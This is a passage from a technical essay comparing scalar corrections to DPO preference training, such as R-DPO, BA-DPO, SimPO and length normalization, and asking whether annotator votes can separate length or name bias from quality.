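HyPO ends up halfway because its scalar correction includes the reference term at half strength. If x = β (S(W) − S(L)), DPO adds x to the preference logit and HyPO adds the smaller of x and 0, which equals x/2 − |x|/2. Here x/2 is the half-strength reference term, and the |x|/2 subtracted from it is a target margin.

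HyPO beat DPO in 55.9% of direct comparisons on Llama 3 8B. For the main benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues also added a stronger reference policy and a constant target margin. In their ablation, the full method led DPO by 8.9 points on average, and by about 4.7 points without the two additions. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the raw win rate rose from 31.4% to 47.9%, but the benchmark's length-adjusted rate rose only from 35.1% to 38.9%. This suggests that the answers became longer, as one would expect from weakening a term that contains length. The results don't show whether the model's words became rarer.

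### Do people and models prefer predictable text?

The reference term keeps the model near its old probabilities, but annotators may have a taste of their own for familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model it as

annotators' reward = true quality + α log π₀(y | x) + noise.

The HelpSteer dataset has separate ratings for the correctness and overall helpfulness of each response. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one large base model to measure predictability and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

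If annotators have this bias, the best policy under the usual objective is proportional to

π₀(y | x)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

An exponent γ above 1 sharpens the distribution. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, so if one of two equally good jokes was twice as likely as the other under the reference policy, it becomes about 100 times as likely. Zhang and colleagues offer this sharpening as an explanation of mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same few answers.

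But that number is probably far too large. The fit used log-likelihoods per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If annotators respond to the average log-likelihood over 100 tokens, the coefficient on the total log-probability is 0.0057, γ is 1.06, and the joke goes from twice as likely to 2.08 times as likely. The bias may well exist, but it may explain little of the collapse for long answers.

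Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer is easier to predict than a muddled one, and annotators should prefer it. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, ran into this problem when they tried to make pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, raised the surprise by 0.77 nats per token and made some of the stories incoherent. In one, a river on a map had not existed for centuries, but a paragraph later it "must've gotten erased". The two authors read eight pairs blind and judged the more predictable story to be better in six.

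The main experiment followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through supervised fine-tuning (in which a model imitates example answers) and then DPO. Models from each stage wrote short stories. The first measure was each story's surprise per token under the other family's base model. The second used the model's own family, subtracting the surprise under its base model from the surprise under its final model, so a negative number means that training made such text less surprising to that family.

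| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2, outside reader | OLMo-2, own family | Zephyr, outside reader | Zephyr, own family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.915 nats | +0.434 | 2.105 nats | +0.243 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −9.2% | −0.121 | −24.9% | −0.139 |
| DPO | −7.0% | −0.567 | −24.0% | −0.325 |

Both Zephyr and OLMo-2 ended up writing more predictable stories. When an outside model scored the stories, the whole increase in predictability came during supervised fine-tuning, and DPO if anything made them slightly less predictable. DPO made the stories more predictable only when the family's own final model scored them. That result is partly circular for Zephyr, because its final model is the DPO model, but OLMo-2 has a further training stage after DPO and shows the same pattern. Preference training here seems to have moved the models toward phrasing particular to their own family rather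 than toward plainer English.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also had the model from every training stage judge the other family's stories. With length held fixed, each extra nat of surprise per token lowered OLMo-2's probability of calling a story better by 5.7 points before training and 6.4 points after DPO. It raised Zephyr's probability by 2.4 points before training and 7.6 points after DPO. DPO therefore gave neither judge a clear new preference for predictable text. However, the test used only ten prompts, and the data don't rule out a shift toward predictable stories of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. Each pair also compared stories from different training stages, so the results can't separate a preference for surprise from a preference for one stage's style.

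Reward models, by contrast, seem to favour common words. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and found that the models overvalued frequent tokens. Because the result concerns corpus frequency in one-token answers, it is limited evidence about paragraphs. There were also exceptions, since one model ranked "felicity" and "sonder" near the top. Some rare tokens are also code fragments or pieces of words, which would be bad answers however common they were.

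Other studies don't agree on a direction either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be too diverse as well as too uniform, depending on the model and the dataset. It also cites evidence that some model families lose most of their diversity in supervised fine-tuning and others in DPO.

The optimizer may add a bias unrelated to votes. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) studies Adam and its relatives, which divide each update by the recent size of the gradients. When a rare token appears, its gradient is large, so the optimizer shrinks the upward step. During the long gap that follows, it shrinks the small downward steps less and less. In a simplified model where the token appears at regular intervals, the token's predicted probability settles at 77% of its true frequency in one setting, and at 3% when appearances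 are ten times sparser. The analysis covers next-token prediction, and whether the effect carries over to DPO is an open question.

### Masking the most common words

In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried leaving common words out of the preference logit, which makes sense if those words carry little information about which response is better. In HH-RLHF, 69 token types made up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the tokens shared by the two responses in a pair. To test how much these tokens matter, the researchers edited responses, had a small ranking model compare the edited versions, and checked its choices against the human votes.

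| What the ranking model saw | Agreement with human votes |
|---|---|
| Full responses | 67.8% |
| Only the frequent tokens | 51.7% |
| Everything except the frequent tokens | 61.4% |
| Responses with as many random tokens removed | 56.7% |

The ranking model unsurprisingly did no better than chance on a string of commas and "the"s, which is hardly a response. Comparing the last two rows is more informative because both edits remove the same amount of text, and removing frequent tokens hurt performance less than the other edit did.

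Their training method sets the implicit-reward terms of frequent tokens to zero in both winning and losing responses, but the model still reads those tokens as context. This changes the direction of a pair's update as well as its weight, so it isn't a scalar correction. With about 50 token types masked, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 50.43% to 53.06% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 49.72% to 52.78% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

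The gain is sensitive to mask size. On Llama, masking about 25 types gave 48.15% and masking about 100 gave 42.70%, both worse than plain DPO. If common words merely added noise, a smaller mask should have given part of the benefit. Giving rarer tokens gradually larger weights gave 50.62%, no real improvement. Masking 50 random types also had no effect, but 50 types chosen at random from more than 100,000 cover almost no text, whereas the 50 most frequent cover over a third of it.

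Besides common words, the mask removes asterisks for bold type, line breaks, digits and the marker that ends a response, all of which are on Saini and colleagues' list of frequent types. The mask therefore changes what the model learns about formatting and about when to stop, and either change could account for the gain.

Saini and colleagues found that less frequent tokens better distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. This doesn't show a preference for rare words, because a token can also distinguish the two by appearing more often in rejected responses.

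### "Delve" and its relatives

Words that language models overuse are the only kind of rare word for which researchers have directly asked people their preferences. Juzek and Ward (2024) had ChatGPT write pairs of abstracts, one with words such as "delve" and "underscores" and one without, and showed them to 201 people in India. The 607 usable ratings slightly favoured the abstracts without these words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). Abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence did worse, perhaps because readers associated the word with AI. Making ChatGPT use particular words may also have made some abstracts worse.

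*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) first compared how the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continued abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, and the verb "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. Of the 814 words that the tuned model used significantly more often than the base model, it also overused 813 compared with the human originals. Juzek and Ward then had the tuned model write 500 versions each of 50 abstracts, scored each version for its overused words, and picked 30 pairs of similar length with very different scores. They left out notorious words such as "delve".

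The study recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workers who often supply preference votes. After exclusions, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of them favored the version with more overused words. A chi-square test gives p < 0.01, but it treats the ratings as independent, even though each person rated many pairs and each pair got about 135 ratings. The paper also fits a model that allows for differences between people and pairs, which puts the share at 0.524 with a standard error of about 0.016. That is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, so the evidence for a preference is weaker than the chi-square test suggests. The very small p-value reported for this model comes from comparing the share with zero.

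Even a preference this small could have a large effect if β is small. A vote share of 52.4% corresponds to a preference logit of 0.096. If DPO fits this logit fully with β = 0.1, the odds of the wordier abstract rise by a factor of 2.6, which is too little to explain a 29-fold increase in "underscore". With β = 0.01, the factor is about 15,000. The two Llama models also differ in instruction tuning, so the votes may not explain the whole increase.

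### What a rarity offset would look like

There appears to be no published test of a feature offset computed from rarity and presented as a correction for it. Writing one down is easy, and DPO already computes the log-probabilities it needs. If annotators favor predictable text, the offset should be positive when the more predictable response wins. With total surprisal as the feature, that gives

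b = −c (S(W) − S(L)),

where c is the assumed strength of the bias. Adding this to DPO's logit changes the coefficient of the reference term from β to β − c. The exponent on the reference policy becomes

γ = 1 + (α − c)/β.

Setting the offset to c = α cancels the typicality bias and returns γ to 1. If the votes are unbiased and c = β, then γ = 0 and the reference policy drops out. Training without the reference term is therefore an extreme case of this offset, and the outputs of length 744 in Liu and colleagues' experiment show what can go wrong. A correction based on total surprisal partly corrects for length, and it pushes toward longer answers.

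Using the mean surprisal per token avoids most of this:

b = −c (mean surprisal of W − mean surprisal of L).

The HelpSteer estimate, taken as a coefficient on the preference logit, gives c = 0.57. If the responses differ by 0.4 nats per token, about the average gap between the stories that OLMo-2 judged, b is 0.23 when the more predictable response wins and −0.23 when the less predictable one wins. The weights at the start of training are 0.44 and 0.56 respectively. This correction is mild, but it would be too strong if part of the 0.57 reflects clearer writing, and the model would then learn to prefer answers that are harder to follow.

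Neither version would help with "delve" and similar words. A reference policy that has already learned the chatbot style gives these words high probability, so they barely raise a response's surprisal. Correcting for them requires a feature that measures overuse, such as Juzek and Ward's score, and an offset that is positive when the response with more overused words wins. Their pairs differed by 5.5 points on average, so a logit of 0.096 implies a coefficient of about 0.017 per point. But the offset would have the wrong sign for pairs where the higher-scoring abstract contained "nuanced", because only 46.6% of ratings favored that abstract, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs.

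## How do the scalar corrections differ?

No one seems to have published a rarity offset, but there are several corrections for length. They differ in where the added number comes from and in whether it depends on which response has the feature. A little arithmetic separates the two kinds. Take responses A and B, and let b_A be the number that the loss adds when A wins and b_B the number that it adds when B wins. Then

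b_A = c − m and b_B = −c − m, with c = (b_A − b_B)/2 and m = −(b_A + b_B)/2.

The first part, c, is a feature offset that accounts for some of A's wins. The second part, m, is a target margin.

### R-DPO puts a price on length

Park and colleagues start from the usual objective and charge the policy α for every token:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − α|y| − β × KL(π, π₀),

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. The reward r is still whatever drives the votes, including any taste for length. The best policy is now proportional to π₀ × exp((r − α|y|)/β), and solving for the reward gives

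r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + α|y| + β log Z(x).

The votes depend on the difference between the two rewards, so the loss becomes

−log σ(u + α(|W| − |L|)).

The sign is easy to get wrong because penalties are usually subtracted. The objective subtracts the penalty from what the policy is trained to maximize, so the loss has to add it back to predict the votes. In the worked case of two equally good responses, an offset of 1.10 with the wrong sign would double the learned gap to 2.20 instead of removing it.

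R-DPO's number is a pure feature offset, and α only means something once it is multiplied by a difference in length. For two responses that differ by 200 tokens:

| α | Shift in the logit | Starting weight if the longer wins | Starting weight if the shorter wins | Vote share the offset explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 73% |
| 0.02 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 98% |

The last column is the share of votes the longer of two equally good responses would get if the offset were exactly right. Setting α to 0.02 therefore means assuming that annotators very strongly favor longer responses. Ferrara and colleagues used 0.005 on MultiPref, a dataset of human judgments, because 0.02 cut the model's answers to less than half their original length.

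The same units help in comparing datasets. In one set of runs, Park and colleagues used an α of 0.01 for the HH-RLHF dialogues and 0.05 for the Reddit summaries. If the two lengths in a pair are independent, they typically differ by about 104 tokens in the dialogues and 19 in the summaries, which are shorter, so the typical offset is about 1 in both despite the fivefold difference in α. Elsewhere the paper lists α values of 0.2 and 0.5 for the summaries, which would make the typical offset about 4 and 10.

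The loss doesn't tie α to the annotators' actual taste, so a developer who trusted the annotators completely and just wanted shorter answers would use the same loss. The earlier rough calculation for HH-RLHF gave a learned preference of 0.0072 per token in log-probability, which an α of about 0.0007 would cancel at β = 0.1. Park and colleagues used 0.005 and 0.01 on that dataset, and with 0.01 the answers still got slightly longer. So α is better understood as a penalty that developers set by looking at the answers they get. At β = 0.1, an α of 0.005 makes a response about 5% less likely for every token in it, compared with plain DPO.

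### Bias-only models

The alternative to choosing the number is to learn it, and researchers had already worked out how to do this for text classifiers. Suppose a classifier must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and 80% of the training examples containing the word "not" are contradictions. The classifier can do fairly well by looking only for "not".

The remedy is to train a second, very simple model whose only input is whether the word "not" is present, and to add its logit to the main model's during training. When "not" appears, this bias-only model contributes ln 4, or 1.39, which by itself predicts the 80%. If the main model starts at a logit of 0, a contradiction containing "not" has a weight of 0.20 in its training, and a non-contradiction containing it has a weight of 0.80. After training, developers use only the main model.

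"Not" is real evidence of a contradiction, even if the dataset exaggerates it. Because the bias-only model accounts for everything its feature can predict, the main model may give the word too little weight.

In preference training, the bias-only model reduces to one coefficient on the difference in a feature between the two responses. R-DPO sets this coefficient by hand, while BA-DPO learns it.

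### BA-DPO learns the offset

To use BA-DPO, a developer first names an attribute. Let δ(y) be 1 if response y has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is

−log σ(u + θ(δ(W) − δ(L))),

which is the simplest kind of feature offset, with θ as its size. With several attributes, each gets its own θ and the offsets add up.

Training adjusts θ and the policy together. Each step moves θ in proportion to the average of

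σ(−u − b) × (δ(W) − δ(L)),

where b is the pair's current offset. Wins for the side with the attribute push θ up and losses push it down, with the same weights that the pairs have in the policy's own update. If the policy never moved from the reference policy, θ would settle at the log-odds with which that side wins.

In MultiPref, the longer response won 73% of the votes on pairs with a clear difference in length, a log-odds of 0.99. When Ferrara and colleagues trained θ alongside the policy, it stopped at 0.77 to 0.81 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and at about 0.7 for an 8-billion-parameter model. They point out that the 0.99 includes every win by the longer response, as if all of them were due to bias. During joint training, the policy also learns what makes an answer good, and this can account for some of those wins, so θ ends up smaller.

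This is an advantage over calculating the number from the win rate, but it depends on how fast θ and the policy learn. The researchers gave θ its own optimizer with a learning rate of 0.01, because otherwise it barely moved. If θ settles before the policy has learned to detect quality, it could absorb some of the effect of quality. The votes can't prevent this because they determine only the sum of θ and the policy's own preference for the attribute.

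Length also needs a threshold, because δ has only two values. Ferrara and colleagues call a response long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner, which puts an offset on 58.7% of the judgments. If the longer response always counted as long, 99.5% of the comparisons would have an offset, and almost none would be left to show what quality looks like without one. The result is a step, whereas R-DPO's offset is a straight line:

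| Lengths in tokens | R-DPO with α = 0.005 | BA-DPO with θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 240 and 200 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 300 and 200 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 600 and 200 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 1,200 and 200 | 5 | 0.8 |

In MultiPref, the longer response's advantage in votes looks more like a step than a steady increase with length. Its log-odds of winning were 0.91 on pairs where it was at least 1.25 times as long, and 1.05 where it was at least three times as long. R-DPO's fixed correction per token would predict a much steeper rise, so it probably overcorrects the pairs with the largest length differences, at least on this dataset. This comparison assumes that the ratio of words to tokens is the same in both responses.

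No fixed reward for length can exactly reproduce the step's offsets. Suppose three responses have 200, 280 and 390 words. The middle one is too close in length to either of the others to get an offset, but the longest and shortest differ enough to get the full 0.8. These offsets therefore don't sum to zero around the cycle of three comparisons, as Bradley-Terry logits must. R-DPO's offsets do, because each response is penalised for its own tokens.

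When a dataset records who cast each vote, BA-DPO can give every annotator k a separate θ_k. If each θ_k is a free parameter, it is trained only on that annotator's votes. With m annotators who cast equal numbers of votes, the average θ_k moves m times more slowly under plain gradient descent than a single shared parameter would. On MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, the Adam optimizer reduces the slowdown to a factor of about 3.5, by the researchers' rough estimate, but the average θ_k still reached only 0.42 by the end of training.

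They solve this by writing θ_k as a shared mean plus a personal deviation, so that every vote on a pair with an offset updates the mean. The deviations help predict how each annotator votes but do little for the policy, which doesn't take the annotator's identity as input and can only learn the part of the bias that annotators share.

### Target margins

Methods with target margins differ in how much separation they ask for. SimPO asks for the same amount everywhere. Its loss is

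−log σ((β/|W|) log π(W | x) − (β/|L|) log π(L | x) − γ),

where γ is a constant. (The division by length is a change to the score itself, and a separate matter from γ.)

Unlike a constant, the correction in DPO with an offset (ODPO) depends on how much better the winner was. Amini and colleagues replace u with u − λf(s_W − s_L), where s_W and s_L are quality scores for the two responses, f is an increasing function and λ sets the strength of the correction.

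Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, worry about the opposite end of the scale. If two responses differ only by a synonym, a constant margin still demands a lead, and the model has to invent a difference to provide it. Their structure-aware DPO makes the margin proportional to a distance between the responses:

−log σ(u − τΔ(W, L)).

The distance Δ can be computed from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, or from the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. In the reported runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the winner's lead exceeded a target on 58.0% of test pairs after DPO, 63.0% after SimPO and 72.3% after structure-aware DPO. These percentages don't measure the quality of the models' answers.

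Mohri and Zhong also argue that some margin is necessary in theory. They prove that for typical neural networks, a loss close to the best achievable one doesn't guarantee a low rate of ranking errors. The proof uses two responses that every model in the class scores almost identically, so the loss is nearly the same whichever one a model ranks higher. This theorem is in some tension with the method, because structure-aware DPO requires almost no lead on such pairs, for example near-synonyms. It is also unclear how much a wrong ranking of two near-synonyms matters.

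A reward model can also supply the margin. Mohri and Zhong suggest using |R(W) − R(L)|, where R is the score from a teacher model. Without the absolute value, the margin would change sign when the responses swapped places, which would make it a feature offset with the teacher's score as the feature. Because the margin is subtracted from the logit, the policy would then learn the log-odds of the votes plus the teacher's score gap. If the teacher's scores favored long answers, that bias would add to the annotators' own.

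*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), or MADPO, also begins by training a reward model, but uses the estimated gap to weight each pair's loss. Hard pairs, with small gaps, get more weight and easy pairs get less, roughly the reverse of ODPO's emphasis. Within a single step, this weight acts like an added number. When u is 0, multiplying a pair's loss by 1.46 gives an update of the same size as a target margin of 1. Over a whole run, the weight and the margin have different effects. If the weight is the same whichever response wins, the gap in the worked case stays at 1.10, whereas the margin raises it to 1.78.

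None of these margins identifies the response that carries the bias. A constant, a distance and an absolute gap would all be the same if the other response had won, so c is 0. ODPO's scores rank the two responses by estimated quality, without accounting separately for length. Some margins are also larger on the pairs that length bias affects, and a larger margin amplifies whatever preference the votes show. Turning a 200-token text into a 300-token one takes at least 100 edits, so the edit distance divided by the longer length is at least a third, however similar the content. A length-biased reward model also tends to produce larger gaps when lengths differ.

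Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give an exact test for whether a set of margins amounts to a feature offset. It does if each response can be assigned a number h such that the margin in every comparison equals h(winner) − h(loser). The rewards can then absorb the margins completely. A constant positive margin fails this test as soon as votes on the same pair go both ways, because h(A) − h(B) and h(B) − h(A) can't both be positive. But if every pair has a single vote and no response appears in two pairs, which is close to the usual situation in preference datasets, suitable values of h always exist. A margin and an offset then differ only through the rule that computes them and the parameters that the model shares across pairs.

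### Changing the score itself

Another group of methods changes the implicit reward instead of adding a number beside it. Length normalization divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

u = (β/|W|) log(π(W | x) / π₀(W | x)) − (β/|L|) log(π(L | x) / π₀(L | x)).

SimPO also divides by length but doesn't use a reference policy. Dividing by length makes the scores much smaller, so these methods need a larger β, and their β values aren't comparable with DPO's.

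In the earlier pair, the winner has 300 tokens, the loser has 200, and training has made every token 5% more likely. DPO's u was 0.49, but the averages per token are equal, so the normalized logit is 0. Adding −0.49 to u would have the same effect at that moment. But the excess grows to 0.95 once every token is 10% more likely, and it changes sign if training makes the tokens less likely, so a fixed offset can't correct it throughout training. Dividing each response's score by its length can, because the amount it removes is always proportional to the score.

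For this pair, R-DPO with an α of 0.005 would add 0.5 to the logit, whereas length normalization lowers it. R-DPO attributes part of the long response's win to length bias in the annotators' votes, so it reduces the pair's weight from 0.38 to 0.27. Length normalization removes the part of the long response's score that came from its extra tokens, which raises the weight to 0.50. This corrects DPO's scoring but not the votes, so if annotators do favor length, a model trained with the normalized loss will still learn that preference.

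Length normalization also changes the direction of the update, which no scalar correction can do. The bracket in the gradient becomes

[gradient of log π(W | x)] / |W| − [gradient of log π(L | x)] / |L|,

so each token of the 200-token response counts 1.5 times as much as each token of the 300-token one. This keeps a long winner from dominating the update through sheer number of tokens.

However, length normalization ties the loss less closely to what the model writes. In the example, the normalized loss treats the two responses as having gained equally. But a model samples whole responses, and because the longer one has 100 extra tokens, each 5% more likely than before, its probability has grown by a factor about 130 times larger than the shorter one's. DPO's own logit includes that difference. Normalization also invalidates the derivation of DPO, because the β log Z(x) terms no longer cancel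 when they are divided by different lengths.

If the winner has 300 tokens and the loser has 200, SamPO sums the log-ratios of only 200 of the winner's tokens, drawn at random. Lu and colleagues considered averaging the log-ratios and multiplying by the mean of the two lengths to restore the usual scale, but preferred sampling because an average erases the variation among tokens. But the sampled sum is, on average, 200 times the winner's mean log-ratio, so SamPO amounts to length normalization multiplied by the shorter length, plus noise from the draw. Tokens outside the draw get no gradient. SamPO also shares length normalization's weakness with whole-response probabilities, which may be why it produced longer answers than DPO when Ferrara and colleagues tried it on MultiPref.

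LMPO mixes both approaches. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, start from SimPO's averaged score, call it d, and use the loss

−log(1 / (1 + h × e^(−(d − λM)))).

The factor h is their home advantage, with the losing response as the home team. Since h × e^(−z) equals e^(−(z − ln h)), it is just a constant target margin of ln h. The other margin, M, is a standardized version of

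(1 − p_W) × (1 − (p_W − p_L)⁵),

where p_W and p_L are the trained model's average token probabilities for the two responses, adjusted for length. The margin is large when the model gives the winner a low probability, and Li and colleagues intend it to stop the winner's probability from falling during training. They took the fifth power from work on machine translation, where it had performed best.

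The length adjustment multiplies each response's average log-probability by the pair's mean length divided by the response's own length. Suppose the responses have 300 and 200 tokens and both average −1 per token. Then p is 0.43 for the longer response and 0.29 for the shorter one. Before standardizing, the margin is 0.57 if the longer response wins and 0.71 if the shorter one wins. Under the split at the start of this section, the adjustment combines a target margin of 0.64 with a feature offset of 0.07, which has the right sign for correcting a bias toward length. The offset changes as the policy changes. Standardizing also subtracts the average margin, so pairs with below-average margins get negative margins.

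Khorasani and colleagues multiply by something different, a learned scale for each prompt. Their reasoning is that annotators agree more on some prompts than on others. With q for the scale and m for a margin based on how strongly the annotator preferred the winner, they compare two logits:

u/q − m and (u − m)/q.

If m is 1 and q is 2, the first version needs a lead of 2 before the logit turns positive. The second needs a lead of 1, as it would without the scale, but its logit changes half as much for a given change in the lead.

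Khorasani and colleagues can't estimate q separately for each prompt because most prompts have only one pair. Instead, they train five pilot models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and use each model to score the pairs from the remaining fifth. They then train a small network to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 from the prompt, and keep it fixed while training the final policy. The scale may reflect disagreement among annotators, but they acknowledge that it can also reflect other errors in the pilot models. They show that greater variation in response length can change the fitted scale even when nothing else differs, so one version of their method also normalizes for length.

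A scale can change how steeply the odds rise with the difference in quality. With q = 2, the predicted vote shares for reward gaps of 1 and 3 are 62% and 82%, compared with 73% and 95% in the plain model. To match this, an additive correction would have to be −0.5 for the first pair and −1.5 for the second, and it would have to change whenever the gap did. But both responses to a prompt share the scale, so it doesn't change the direction of the update. Dividing a reward gap of zero by any scale also leaves it at zero, so a scale can't explain why annotators prefer one of two equally good responses. In the worked case, a scale of 2 without a margin gives a learned gap of 2.20, because a 75% majority among noisier votes implies a larger difference in reward. A scale of 0.5 gives 0.55. No scale brings the gap to 0, but the right feature offset does.

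### The methods side by side

| Method | Change to the loss | Where the number comes from | Effect on the update | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-DPO | adds α(\|W\| − \|L\|) | α chosen by hand | less weight when the longer wins, more when the shorter wins | feature offset |
| BA-DPO | adds θ(δ(W) − δ(L)) | θ learned from the votes | less weight for wins that fit the learned bias, more for wins against it | feature offset |
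| SimPO | subtracts γ, averages log-probabilities | constant | more weight for every pair, new direction | target margin and new score |
| ODPO | subtracts λf(s_W − s_L) | quality scores | more weight for clear wins | target margin |
| MADPO | multiplies the loss | reward model's gap | more weight for hard pairs | loss weight that acts like a target margin |
| Structure-aware DPO | subtracts τΔ(W, L) | distance between the texts | more weight for dissimilar pairs | target margin |
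| Length normalization | divides each score by its length | token counts | new direction | new score |
| SamPO | sums equally many tokens | random draw | new direction | new score |
| LMPO | averages log-probabilities, subtracts λM + ln h | the policy's own probabilities, constant h | new direction, weight varies with M | new score and target margin, with a small feature offset |
| Learned scale | divides the logit by q | network trained on pilot models | same direction, new steepness | new score, usually with a target margin |

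## Can votes tell a shared bias from quality, and what else could?

A feature offset has to be the right size, and BA-DPO sets that size from the votes, which only partly measure how biased the annotators are. Votes can show that one annotator likes long answers more than another does, but not how much of the annotators' shared preference for length is bias and how much is a correct judgment that longer answers are better.

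### The same votes from different biases

In BA-DPO's model, annotator k compares responses A and B with the preference logit

r(A) − r(B) + θ_k(δ(A) − δ(B)),

where r is the reward, δ is 1 for a response with the feature and 0 for one without it, and θ_k is the annotator's bias. Now add a number c to the reward of every response with the feature, and subtract c from every annotator's bias. The logit becomes

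r(A) + cδ(A) − r(B) − cδ(B) + (θ_k − c)(δ(A) − δ(B)).

The reward terms add c(δ(A) − δ(B)) to the logit and the bias term subtracts the same amount, so the logit does not change. This holds for every annotator and every pair, so the vote probabilities are the same for every value of c, and we cannot determine c from votes, however many we collect.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove the converse. Apart from c, the only freedom left is the one DPO always has, to add the same number to the rewards of both responses in a pair. Suppose two annotators judged the same pair, and only one of its responses has the feature. If the reward difference in that pair rises by c, both annotators' biases must fall by c to keep their vote probabilities unchanged. If chains of such shared pairs link all the annotators, the same c applies to everyone. The votes then determine the difference between any two annotators'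 biases, but not the average bias.

In the simulated votes on signed responses, where the researchers knew each annotator's true bias, the learned biases correlated with the true ones at 0.95 for gender-coded names and 0.98 for race-coded names. A correlation stays the same when every learned bias shifts by the same amount, so these figures don't show whether the average learned bias is right. For race-coded names, the true average was 1.13, while the three groups' learned averages (1.90, −0.22 and 0.83) have a mean of 0.84.

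To see what c does to a model, take one letter in two versions, signed Emily Miller and Greg Miller. One annotator picks Emily's version 82% of the time, which is a logit of 1.5, and another picks it 62% of the time, a logit of 0.5. Let the tilt, a, be the extra implicit reward that the model gives to Emily's version. The rest of the letter cancels, so annotator k's logit is a + θ_k. Because the implicit reward is β times a log-ratio, raising the tilt by c multiplies the model's odds of signing as Emily by e^(c/β). With β = 0.1:

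| Tilt a | First annotator's bias | Second annotator's bias | Predicted votes for Emily | Odds of Emily, compared with the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 82% and 62% | × 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 82% and 62% | × 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 82% and 62% | × 148 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 82% and 62% | × 22,026 |

In the last row, the name Emily makes a letter better, and the two annotators err in opposite directions. In the first row, the name adds no quality and both annotators favor it. Nobody believes that a signature makes a letter better, as the last row assumes, but that judgment doesn't come from the votes.

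Moving from one row to another changes what counts as bias without changing any prediction about the votes. In this exact sense, a scalar correction can relabel a preference. The resulting models are still very different. If the reference policy signs as Emily half the time, the models in the four rows do so 50%, 73%, 99.3% and practically 100% of the time.

R-DPO has the same ambiguity, since one can add c per token to the reward and subtract c from α. A developer could try to resolve it by assuming how quality and bias each vary with length, for example that quality rises smoothly while bias jumps once a response is 1.5 times as long as its partner. The developer could then use the votes to separate the two, but the result would depend on that assumption being right.

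### Choosing c

Ferrara and colleagues describe two rules for choosing c, which they call anchors. Anchoring to the reference policy sets the tilt to 0, so that the trained model gives a response and its twin without the feature the same odds as the reference policy did. Anchoring to a target starts from a rate that the developer wants to see in the outputs. If the model now shows the feature at rate p and the target is t, the tilt has to change by

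c = β × (ln(t/(1 − t)) − ln(p/(1 − p))).

The 8-billion-parameter reference policy signs with a woman's name with probability 0.465, and a c of only 0.014 brings that to one half. The DPO model trained from it signs with a woman's name with probability 0.967, which takes a c of −0.34 to bring to one half.

They tested target anchoring on their smaller DPO model, where this probability was 0.96. They took signed answers that the model itself had written, changed only the first name to make pairs, and trained on every pair in both orders, with no annotators involved. For the two orders together the loss is

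−log σ(u + b) − log σ(−u − b),

which is smallest at u = −b, so the offset b alone sets the tilt that the model learns. The b that the formula gives brought the probability down to only 0.74 in 1,000 steps. After the researchers enlarged b to make up for the shortfall, it averaged 0.50 over three runs, and the length and judged quality of the answers hardly changed.

Even a target of one half has to be defined over either the model's probabilities or its sampled answers, because the two can differ. In one run, the probabilities over the whole list of names were balanced, but 69% of the signatures in the sampled answers carried a Black woman's name. The sampling procedure discards unlikely tokens, which favors groups of names that begin with the same few letters.

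Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of anchor normative, which seems right. A model could sign letters with women's names half the time, as often as women sign such letters, or as often as it did before preference training. The right choice depends on what the model is for and whom it affects, and more votes of the same kind wouldn't change it.

The researchers describe the reference policy's rate as an accident of pretraining, though it can look neutral because nobody has to state a number. In their experiments, the rate also depended partly on the votes, because they had fine-tuned each reference policy on the responses that most annotators preferred. For the names, they first re-signed those responses at random, which is why the smaller model started balanced. They describe no such step for length, so annotators who favor long answers had probably lengthened the reference policy's answers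 before BA-DPO began.

They also argue that length has no fair value, so the reference policy is the only sensible anchor for it. That seems a little too strong, because a developer who raises R-DPO's α until the answers have an acceptable length is anchoring to an unwritten target.

### Why training settles on one answer

BA-DPO does return a single θ, even though the loss has no preference among the rows of the table. How it gets there is easiest to see with one tilt a, one shared bias θ and the earlier case in which the longer of two equally good responses wins 75% of the votes. The loss depends only on a + θ, so its derivative is the same for both. Gradient descent therefore moves them in proportion to their learning rates until the sum reaches ln 3, or 1.10. Starting both at zero, with β = 0.1:

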